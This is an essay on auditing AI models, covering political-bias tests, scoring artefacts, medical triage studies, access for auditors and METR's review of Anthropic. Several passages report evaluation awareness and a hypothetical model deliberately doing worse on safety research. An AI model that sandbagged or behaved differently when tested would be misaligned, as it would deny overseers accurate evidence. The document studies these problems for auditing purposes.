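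The lack of a neutral option can exaggerate a leaning too. When it can answer freely, a model might take no side on 90 of 100 political questions, lean left on 7 and lean right on 3. If an auditor forbids neutral answers and the other 90 split in the same proportion, the model will lean left on 70 questions and right on 30. Both descriptions are accurate, but a user who never forces a choice will see a one-sided answer only one time in ten. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) raised this kind of doubt in a talk on the GPT-4 and political bias studies, asking whether such tests measure something intrinsic to the model or an artefact of the prompt.

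Later studies addressed some of these weaknesses. Motoki and other researchers asked GPT-4 to answer Pew Research Center survey questions as an average American would, then compared its answers with those of real Americans. They again found deviations to the left, according to Cosmos' *ChatGPT leans left-wing, study says*. They added two other methods because people do not typically use a chatbot to fill in surveys. At Stanford, Andrew Hall and two co-authors asked users what they thought of models' answers on contentious topics. Both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant, as Harrison (2025) reports, and many models could produce answers that more users trusted when prompted to be more neutral. Agreement between the parties makes it harder to dismiss the finding as partisan resentment. However, the study measured users' perceptions, and an accurate answer can seem slanted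 if the facts favour one side.

OpenAI published its own measurement, *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, in October 2025. The company criticised multiple-choice tests such as the Political Compass for covering only a small part of everyday use. It instead wrote roughly 500 open-ended prompts, covering 100 topics from five positions ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A language model, GPT-5 thinking, graded each answer from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason.

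The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Answers to neutral and mildly slanted prompts were close to objective by this standard, while charged prompts produced moderate bias. Strongly worded liberal prompts pulled answers further from objectivity than strongly worded conservative ones did. This is compatible with the outside studies, though it shows how models react to charged language rather than what they say by default.

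OpenAI set the standard and supplied the grader. Its staff wrote the reference answers that guided the grading, following the company's own rules for how ChatGPT should behave. GPT-5 thinking was one of the models tested. An outsider with a different view of balance could run the same prompts and reach a different verdict.

OpenAI also applied the test to a sample of real traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. As with the COMPAS error rates, the figure depends on the choice of total, which here includes every recipe and homework answer. If one response in 1,000 dealt with politics, the estimate would allow up to 10% of political responses to show bias. If one in 50 did, it would allow up to 0.5%. OpenAI attributes the low rate partly to the rarity of politically slanted questions, but it doesn't say how rare they are. Publishing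 that share would reveal nothing about any user and would make the estimate much easier to interpret. Outsiders cannot calculate the share because query access gives them only the answers to their own questions.

Anthropic uses matched prompts for the same purpose in its "Paired Prompts" test, which it has used to assess each of its models since February 2025. The test puts requests on the same topic from opposing political positions and compares the responses. The grader judges only whether the two responses are equally good, so the test doesn't need a perfectly neutral answer as a reference. That judgement depends on the grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that when the company replaced its Claude grader with OpenAI's GPT-5 on 250 prompts, the results changed most for Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair as even-handed when one response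 sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked, while Claude counted such a response as a failure. The disagreement is about whether polite evasion is a form of bias, so testing more prompts would not resolve it.

### When an all-or-nothing score produces a jump

An auditor's scoring method can also create the appearance of a sudden change. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted it. If many abilities appear this way, tests of current models give little warning of what later models will be able to do.

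In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of the reported jumps came from the scoring. Researchers often use exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, then for an answer of ten tokens:

> probability of a fully correct answer = p¹⁰

| Tokens correct | Average wrong tokens per answer | Answers fully correct |
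|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 65% | 3.5 | 1.3% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |

In each of the last three rows, the share of tokens correct is 15 percentage points higher than in the row above. The exact-match score rises by about 1 point, then 9, then 49. The model improved by the same amount each time, but someone who saw only the last column might suppose that something inside it had changed abruptly between the third row and the fourth.

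Small tests strengthen the illusion, because a reader may take a score of zero to mean that the ability is absent. A model that gets half its tokens correct gives a fully correct answer about once in 1,000 attempts, so it has a 91% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions.

The calculation is valid only if errors are independent, and often they are not. A model may get some answers entirely right and others entirely wrong. With 80% of tokens correct, the share of fully correct answers could be as high as 80% if all the errors fall in the same fifth of the answers, or as low as zero if they are spread across every answer. An auditor therefore cannot derive one share from the other and has to measure both.

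Smooth measures can be difficult to use on a closed model because the best one is the probability that the model gives to each correct token, which vendors do not always disclose. When Anthropic tested for political bias, it took the Claude grader's verdicts from token probabilities, but for the GPT-5 grader it had only the written output. An outsider without token probabilities can count partly correct answers or repeat each question many times, but both methods are cruder.

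Researchers still disagree about how much of emergence this argument explains. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), rejects the claim that the abilities "evaporate" under other measures. It also objects to the critics' count of emergent results in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, because the critics set a high bar for calling a result emergent. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts that a jump in a pass-or-fail score proves little. It uses continuous measures instead and reports some abrupt changes in small models, a possibility that Schaeffer and his co-authors had left open. An overview, *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026), still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

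Exact match is still the right score for some purposes. For example, a phone number with one wrong digit is useless, so its user cares about the last column of the table. But a jump in that column does not by itself show that the model changed suddenly.

### The emergencies that ChatGPT Health missed

The dispute over the Mount Sinai study also centered on how answers were scored. Its most widely reported finding was that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the doctors on the team thought necessary. OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold" and was misleading about real-world performance. According to Medical Economics, the company said that patients are supposed to answer follow-up questions, whereas the study required a recommendation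 from a single message.

The 52% stands for 33 of 64 responses, which came from only two medical conditions. The counts below combine the study's main results with its separate check on four textbook emergencies:

| Emergency | Responses | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack, with test results | 16 | 13 |
| Asthma attack, symptoms only | 16 | 15 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, with test results | 16 | 5 |
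| Diabetic ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 | 0 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis, aortic dissection | 128 | 0 |

Diabetic ketoacidosis is a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Across all 192 responses, the under-triage rate is 17%. Neither figure estimates how often the service would miss an emergency among its users, because the researchers chose the conditions and did not weight them by how common they are. The evidence for a specific weakness is better. ChatGPT Health advised the asthma patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 28 of 32 responses, and in one of those it had identified a warning sign in the patient's blood test.

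In the first version of *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera of Macquarie University in Australia blamed the format of the Mount Sinai prompts, which forbade clarifying questions and required a single letter as the answer. They tested five general models on an asthma case of their own, running each model 25 times with a single-letter answer and 25 times with a free-text answer. GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department only 4 times when it had to pick a letter, but recommended emergency care all 25 times in free text. Two Gemini models showed the same pattern, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

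A later version of the paper undercut that explanation. Fraile Navarro and colleagues took Mount Sinai's own vignettes, ran them on six models, and varied the wording and the answer format separately. For the four emergency vignettes behind the 52% figure, the results were:

| Wording of the prompt | Form of the answer | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with explanation | 17% |
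| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten in a patient's language | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten in a patient's language | One letter | 21% |

The free-text answers now looked worse. The researchers withdrew their general claim that natural conversation restores the models' performance and narrowed the paper's title. Much of the change came from the grading. Two language models converted each free-text answer into a letter, but many answers were conditional, such as advice to check blood sugar now, see a doctor today, and go to the emergency department if the reading is high. The graders recorded that advice as C, one level below an emergency, and every under-triaged free-text answer was a C. A doctor who reviewed a sample rated 20 of 23 answers as safe and disagreed with Mount Sinai's view that the asthma patient needed the emergency department at once. That was one doctor's opinion on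 a small, hand-picked sample, but it raises the possibility that part of the 52% reflects disagreement among doctors.

But the format cannot explain all of the under-triage. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports that OpenEvidence, another medical AI product, under-triaged 12.5% of emergencies on the same benchmark. The Macquarie researchers did not test ChatGPT Health because OpenAI did not offer it in Australia at the time. Their work shows that the under-triage rate for general models depends heavily on the format, but not that ChatGPT Health was safe.

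Researchers at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, and Carnegie Mellon University proposed another explanation. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, argue that a recommendation depends on two things: how likely an emergency is, and how bad it would be to miss one compared with sending someone to hospital needlessly. Let *p* be the probability of an emergency, and let *r* be the cost of a missed emergency divided by the cost of a needless referral. Not referring the patient has an expected cost of *p* × *r*, and referring has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Referral is therefore the better choice when:

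> p > 1 / (1 + r)

If a missed emergency is five times as bad as a needless referral, the model should refer anyone with more than a 17% chance of an emergency. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. The Mount Sinai prompts did not specify this ratio, so each model applied its own.

Yamin and colleagues asked several models for the probability and the recommendation in separate queries. All the models ranked patients by risk well, with AUCs between 0.95 and 0.99, compared with about 0.7 for COMPAS. One of them, GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind ChatGPT Health, caught roughly 50% more emergencies when told that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless referral. The researchers concluded that an unstated preference against needless referrals explains much of the under-triage.

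This explanation fits poorly with one result. A model that merely became more cautious should catch more emergencies and also send more people to hospital needlessly, but GPT-5-mini's needless referrals did not increase. Without the instruction, then, it was missing emergencies it could have caught with no increase in needless referrals, which is a fault in its decisions and not just a difference in priorities. The researchers partly acknowledge this, noting that ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probability estimates would have allowed at the same rate of false alarms, possibly because the product did not apply any single ratio consistently.

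None of these studies tested OpenAI's main objection, that real patients would have answered follow-up questions. An outsider could test it with query access alone. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose writing the patient's replies in advance, letting the model ask any questions, and scoring only its final recommendation. They call this the most important missing experiment in the field, including in their own work. It would not show how real patients describe an asthma attack, and OpenAI's conversation records would be better evidence of that.

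Such an experiment would have to use a newer version of the product, because the one that the Mount Sinai team tested over three days in January 2026 is no longer publicly accessible. OpenAI has not disclosed that version's system prompt or exact configuration. Anyone can still recount the 960 saved responses, as researchers have done with ProPublica's file.

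## 2024 to 2026: what access beyond queries has settled and what it has not

Disputes over ChatGPT's health advice and political leaning stayed open partly because outsiders with query access could see only the answers to their own prompts. Since 2024, researchers have argued about what else an auditor needs, and a few vendors have let outside evaluators see confidential files. Between August and October 2026, Anthropic showed one team its internal figures on how fast its models were improving. The team's main result still depended on which trend line it fitted to those figures, much as the COMPAS race coefficient may depend on how the analysis handles age.

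### The case for more than queries

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that query access, which it calls black-box access, cannot support a rigorous audit. It calls for two kinds of internal access. White-box access lets an auditor examine and modify the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training. Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model, such as training data, documentation and the results of the vendor's own tests.

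Their central objection is that queries reveal only the failures an auditor happens to trigger. An auditor who sends 3,000 typical prompts and sees no dangerous answer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If the service answered a billion prompts a day, that would still allow up to a million dangerous answers daily. With the weights, the auditor can calculate how each small change to a prompt alters the probability of a dangerous answer, and use this to search for prompts that produce one. The auditor can also retrain a copy of the model. If a model always refuses to explain how to make a poison, but does so after brief retraining on unrelated examples, then the original model already contained the information and the queries had tested only whether it would refuse.

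*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for queries. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and lists its advantages: it works on any kind of model, carries fewer risks than stronger access, and tests how the system behaves in practice. The paper also discusses when an audit needs more access, so the two papers are less opposed than their titles suggest. An auditor who has the weights still needs queries, because the weights alone do not show how the system prompt and filters affect the finished product.

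Vendors object to deeper access on grounds of security, trade secrets and cost. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model, so every copy held outside the vendor adds a risk of theft, and attackers also target evaluators. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, lists two security incidents from 2026 in its *Updates*. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its public systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Casper and colleagues answer that the weights can stay with the vendor, which can run the auditor's tools on its own servers or let the auditor work on site.

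To protect a vendor's trade secrets, they propose confidentiality contracts like those that bind financial auditors. Such contracts can also keep the findings from the public. The court order that let Cynthia Rudin read the COMPAS formulas protected the vendor's secrets but also kept the findings from the public.

This kind of work takes considerable staff time. METR's work at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half people eleven weeks, and it covered one question about one company. METR took no payment from Anthropic. In the six months to August 2026, it raised commitments of around $71 million, which few research groups could match.

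### Which question each kind of access answers

| Access | Question it can answer | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed model versions | Did behaviour change between two dates, and can a second team repeat the test? | What users are getting today |
| Sampling probabilities | How likely is a given answer, even a rare one? | How often users send prompts that lead to it |
| Weights | Can the model do something it normally refuses to do? | How often it does so in use |
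| Training data | Had the model already seen the test questions? | Which examples caused a behaviour |
| Usage records | How often do real users meet the problem? | What happened to them afterwards |
| Staff interviews | What do the vendor's figures mean, and what is missing from them? | Whether the staff are right about causes |

Access to token probabilities can save an auditor a great deal of work. If a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an auditor would have to repeat the prompt about 30,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it. An auditor who can see the probability of each token in that answer can multiply those probabilities to get the 1-in-10,000 figure in a single calculation.

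Usage records would have settled the questions that queries left open in the ChatGPT disputes, such as how often patients with real emergencies received bad advice. But they are the hardest records to share because they contain users' private conversations.

A vendor's staff can sometimes resolve an auditor's doubt by answering questions. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it sent the company an "assurance checklist". METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. But an auditor who cannot check any of these answers against records has to trust the vendor.

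Staff surveys are weaker evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic argued, partly from an internal survey, that the risk of a catastrophe from its current models automating research was very low. METR (2026) found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that the company had counted a missing reply as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the published case alone.

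### Is the audited model the one in use?

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* calls the results of a black-box audit "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. That holds only if the vendor gives the auditor and the public the same model and the model behaves the same way in a test as in public use.

Vendors sometimes submit a special version of a model. In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation took second place on LMArena, a site where users vote on pairs of anonymous answers. TechCrunch reported that the version the public could download came 32nd.

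An auditor can test whether a public service still runs the audited version of a model by sending both the same prompts many times and comparing their answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced such a test and applied it to 31 commercial services that claimed to run Meta's openly available models. The answers from 11 of them differed from those of the original weights. For a closed model, the auditor needs saved answers from the audited version or continued access to it.

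This kind of test detects broad changes better than narrow ones. If a vendor altered a model's answers to only 1 prompt in 500, an auditor who compared 100 random prompts would have an 82% chance of missing all the affected ones. The auditor should also send the prompts from ordinary accounts, because a vendor that recognises an auditor's account could route its prompts to a different model.

A vendor that knows the test has an easier option, which is to train the model on it. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 10% of medical prompts, and the vendor trains it to answer all 500 prompts in a published test correctly without improving it otherwise. The model now scores 100% on that test. If the auditor writes 50 new prompts of the same kind and keeps them secret until the test, the model has only about a 0.5% chance of giving no unsafe answers. When the vendor runs the model, the prompts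 are harder to keep secret because they pass through its servers. The auditor therefore needs new prompts for every round.

Even new prompts may not be enough if a model can detect that it is being tested. Transformer reported that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, had early access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra but concluded that the model's awareness of being tested made the test results weak evidence. An auditor could compare test answers with answers from real use, but that requires usage records.

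### Proofs that keep the model secret

Secure hardware offers a more direct check on which model is running:

1. The vendor publishes a hash of the weights and the surrounding software. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing one number in the file changes the code, but nobody can recover the weights from it.
2. The auditor tests the model that has this hash.
3. When the model later serves the public, a protected part of the chip calculates the hash of what it has loaded and signs the result with a secret key.
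4. Anyone can check the signature and compare the two hashes.

The method can show that the audited model and the public one are identical, but any update, however harmless, changes the hash, and the auditor must then decide whether to test again. The method also depends on the chip's key staying secret. In October 2025 university researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted such keys from protected systems with less than $1,000 of equipment. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, but the weakness is still serious for audits because the party under audit usually owns the machines or rents them from a close partner.

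A cryptographic technique called a zero-knowledge proof avoids the need to trust the chip. The vendor publishes a commitment to its weights, similar to a hash, and attaches to each answer a mathematical proof that the committed weights produced it. Whoever checks the proof learns nothing else about the weights. However, the proofs take a lot of computation. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang needed up to 15 minutes to prove a single run of a model with 13 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Even with faster methods, proving a random sample of answers would take much less computation than proving all of them.

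Such a proof would take very little computation for a formula as small as the one behind the COMPAS scores. Northpointe could have proved, without revealing any weights, that a single formula with no race input had produced every score in Broward County. But this would not have explained why Black defendants with similar known records scored higher, which was the subject of the dispute. ProPublica had not claimed that race was an input.

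### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic is the fullest public example of what an outsider can do with internal access. METR wanted to know whether AI was speeding up the company's own AI research. It could not learn this from queries, because the relevant evidence concerns unreleased models and how the company works.

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff reviewed benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, the computing power used in training, staff numbers, employee surveys and data on how employees used AI. They also received measurements from different stages of training and forecasts for a future model, according to a passage of the report quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). They interviewed about 15 employees. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions.

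METR could not search Anthropic's systems freely, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests and that METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models. METR therefore relied on test scores that Anthropic had produced.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR added that it would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

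### How "twice as fast" depends on the line

The main public evidence is an index called AECI, Anthropic's version of an index developed by the research group Epoch AI. It combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, so that an analyst can compare models that took different tests. METR compared how steeply the index rose before and after October 2025. In its simplest form, the model behind such a comparison is two straight lines that meet at a break point:

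> index = a + b × (time) + c × (time since the break)
>
> speed-up = (b + c) / b

The last term of the first equation is zero before the break. METR estimated that the trend sped up by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The later trend is about 29 points a year, according to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, so the earlier trend must have been about 15 points a year.

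The confidence interval assumes that the form of the model is right. When METR varied its analysis choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. An earlier calculation by Anthropic shows how much the break point alone can matter. The company fitted the same kind of trend in the technical report for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from earlier in 2026, and *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on that report, gives the results:

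| Model at which the trend breaks | Points a year before | Points a year after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Anthropic released these three models within five months of one another. The choice among them hardly affects the earlier slope. The 4.28 is the least trustworthy of the three figures because so few models come after the last break that one strong model can determine the later slope.

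Another choice is whether to allow a sudden jump. Mythos belongs to a new and larger family of models, and a larger model might raise the index once without making later progress any faster. If the index rose by 29 points in a year and *J* of those points came from a single jump, then:

> speed-up = (29 − J) / 15

The speed-up is 1.9 with no jump, 1.6 with a jump of 5 points, and 1 (no lasting change) with a jump of 14 points. When dprkay redrew METR's chart with both a jump and a new slope, the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one. Starting the new slope ten weeks after the first version of Mythos, to give researchers time to use it, raised the ratio to 1.69.

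Internal access did most to settle this point. Mowshowitz argues that the scores of the unreleased models rule out the view that progress jumped once with Mythos and then continued at its old pace, which an analyst could still argue from public models alone. Mowshowitz also notes that these scores raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Some of them may add less information than they appear to, because two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones, and dprkay suspects that they are different versions of the same underlying model.

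Fitting a curve would give yet another estimate of the current pace, so two analysts could agree on every score and still disagree about the pace. Epoch AI compared seven shapes to test whether AI progress has accelerated, including straight lines with and without a break, a quadratic and an exponential. On a quadratic, the pace rises steadily, with no single date of change. If the pace averaged 15 points a year in METR's earlier period and 29 in the later one, a quadratic that matches both averages would have reached about 34 points a year by October 2026, or 2.3 times the earlier average.

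A ratio of slopes also assumes that a one-point rise in the index represents the same amount of progress at every level. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examines a similar assumption in another METR measure, which expresses an AI's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete half the time. METR had assumed a straight-line relation between difficulty for an AI and the logarithm of the time a human needs. Fithian used a spline, as Rudin and colleagues had for age in COMPAS, and found the relation nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the AECI scale were similarly uneven, part of the measured speed-up could come from the scale.

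The earlier period may also be a poor baseline. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests a third explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, while Anthropic's did not change until late 2025. If Anthropic's doubling is the same one-off improvement a year later, it is little evidence that AI is speeding up research. METR itself listed an unusually slow earlier rate among the reasons it might be wrong.

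### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but said this estimate was substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause.

Researchers also need computing power for experiments, however, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this accounts for much of the change. Tadepalli uses a simple equation in which software progress depends on research labour and on the computing power available for experiments:

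> software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If AI makes researchers much more productive, the company has good reason to give them more computing power to test their extra ideas. If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain in the equation, measured in logarithms. Multiplying METR's 80% by that share gives 44%, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because the company may have bought the extra computing power only because AI had made its researchers faster.

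The same kind of equation produces very different estimates of how much faster the researchers work, depending on the assumptions. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, starts from a doubling in the overall rate of progress. Because software is only one source of progress, Cotra reasons that software improvement must have sped up two to three times. If labour and computing power matter equally, and computing power has grown no faster than before, labour must have sped up by the square of that, or four to nine times. With Tadepalli's exponents, the range is 3.5 to 7.4 times. If computing power sped up in step with labour, labour would need to have sped up only two to three times.

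Cotra's best guess is about ten times, after allowing for good ideas becoming harder to find, and Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. The staff reports are weak support for that guess, since part of METR's criticism of the February survey was that people find it hard to judge such effects.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. According to METR, the company wanted to withhold confidential details that might help competitors develop AI faster. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

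This let readers check only part of METR's work. The public report included a chart of the index, and within days dprkay could redraw it with different lines. Outsiders can't check the 80% estimate because the reasons for it are redacted. One Anthropic researcher offered METR a rival explanation for the acceleration, but it appears in the report as "[redacted non-AI factor]".

Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a competitor could benefit from knowing which research methods work. But the company also chose what to remove, and it has an interest in how outsiders judge its pace. As a partial safeguard, METR negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, and reported that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how the company divided its computing power between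 improving capabilities and safety research.

Redactions on this scale are not inevitable. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in an earlier METR study of the risk that AI agents inside the companies could act without authorisation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. The study's subject probably made a difference, because evidence about risks helps competitors less than evidence about research methods does.

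METR disclosed two pressures on its independence. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. ProPublica did not have to worry about losing access, because Florida's open-records laws gave it the COMPAS scores regardless of Northpointe's opinion of the results.

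### METR's criticism of the August risk report

Internal access also let METR compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written privately. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was a speed-up factor of just under two. The company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to Brinsa. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

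The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". As Cotra summarises it, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly be due to AI. An estimate of 1.9 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 cannot show whether progress has reached twice the earlier rate. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

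According to Cotra, Anthropic said in an early November filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra concludes from METR's findings that the company has already crossed it, but the redactions include METR's reasons for attributing the speed-up to AI.

### A gap that a vendor could measure but not explain

Anthropic controlled what METR could see and publish. But even an investigator with no such limits might measure a problem without finding its cause. Suppose a vendor suspects that its new model does worse work on safety research than on other research and does not disclose this.

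The vendor could write each coding task in two versions, one presented as safety research and the other as research to make models more capable. Suppose the new model completes 20% of the safety versions and 30% of the others, while an earlier model completes 25% of each. The earlier model's equal scores would suggest that the safety versions aren't harder, because it should do worse on them if they were.

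Matched tasks are a form of query, so an outsider with access to both models and enough suitable tasks could find the same gap. With internal access, the vendor could also investigate when the gap arose by testing copies saved at different stages of training. It might learn that the gap grew during reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. The model's written reasoning might also contain ethical doubts about the tasks on which it did badly.

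Neither finding would identify the cause. The model might do worse because of its doubts, or something in its training might produce both the doubts and the poor work. The timing would only narrow the search to a stage with a very large number of tasks and rewards. To test one of them, the vendor could retrain the model without it and see whether the gap disappeared. This resembles changing one answer in a questionnaire, but it would be far more expensive and could fail if several elements contributed. The vendor may therefore not have the explanation an auditor wants, even if it discloses all its files.

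### What the rules require in December 2026

The European Union has the more detailed rules on access. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission has had the power to enforce the Act's duties for general-purpose models since August 2026.

The code's chapter on safety applies to the most capable models. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified outside evaluators test these models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a suitable evaluator after a proper search. They also agree that, after release, they will give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, its written reasoning where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. A company can provide this access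 through a programming interface without handing over the weights. The code also forbids retaliation against evaluators who publish their findings and follow its rules on responsible testing.

This access is mostly through queries, but to versions that ordinary customers cannot use. An evaluator who can compare the versions with and without safeguards can learn whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or merely refuses to use it. Casper and colleagues wanted the weights partly for this reason. The Act itself lets the Commission demand more, including source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, but the Act still applies to the company.

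Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with US President Trump in September 2026. It commits them to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary, though the White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

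Each company has agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By the same date, each is to form an internal team to monitor safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, minimum internal standards for those controls are due, and the companies aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance.

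An auditor could therefore start work a month before the standards it is supposed to check are in place. Stan notes that the companies have set no date for finishing the audits. None of the dated commitments covers what an auditor may see, whether a company may redact the findings, or whether anyone will publish them. METR's agreement with Anthropic did cover redactions, which is how the public knows that most of the key evidence is missing.
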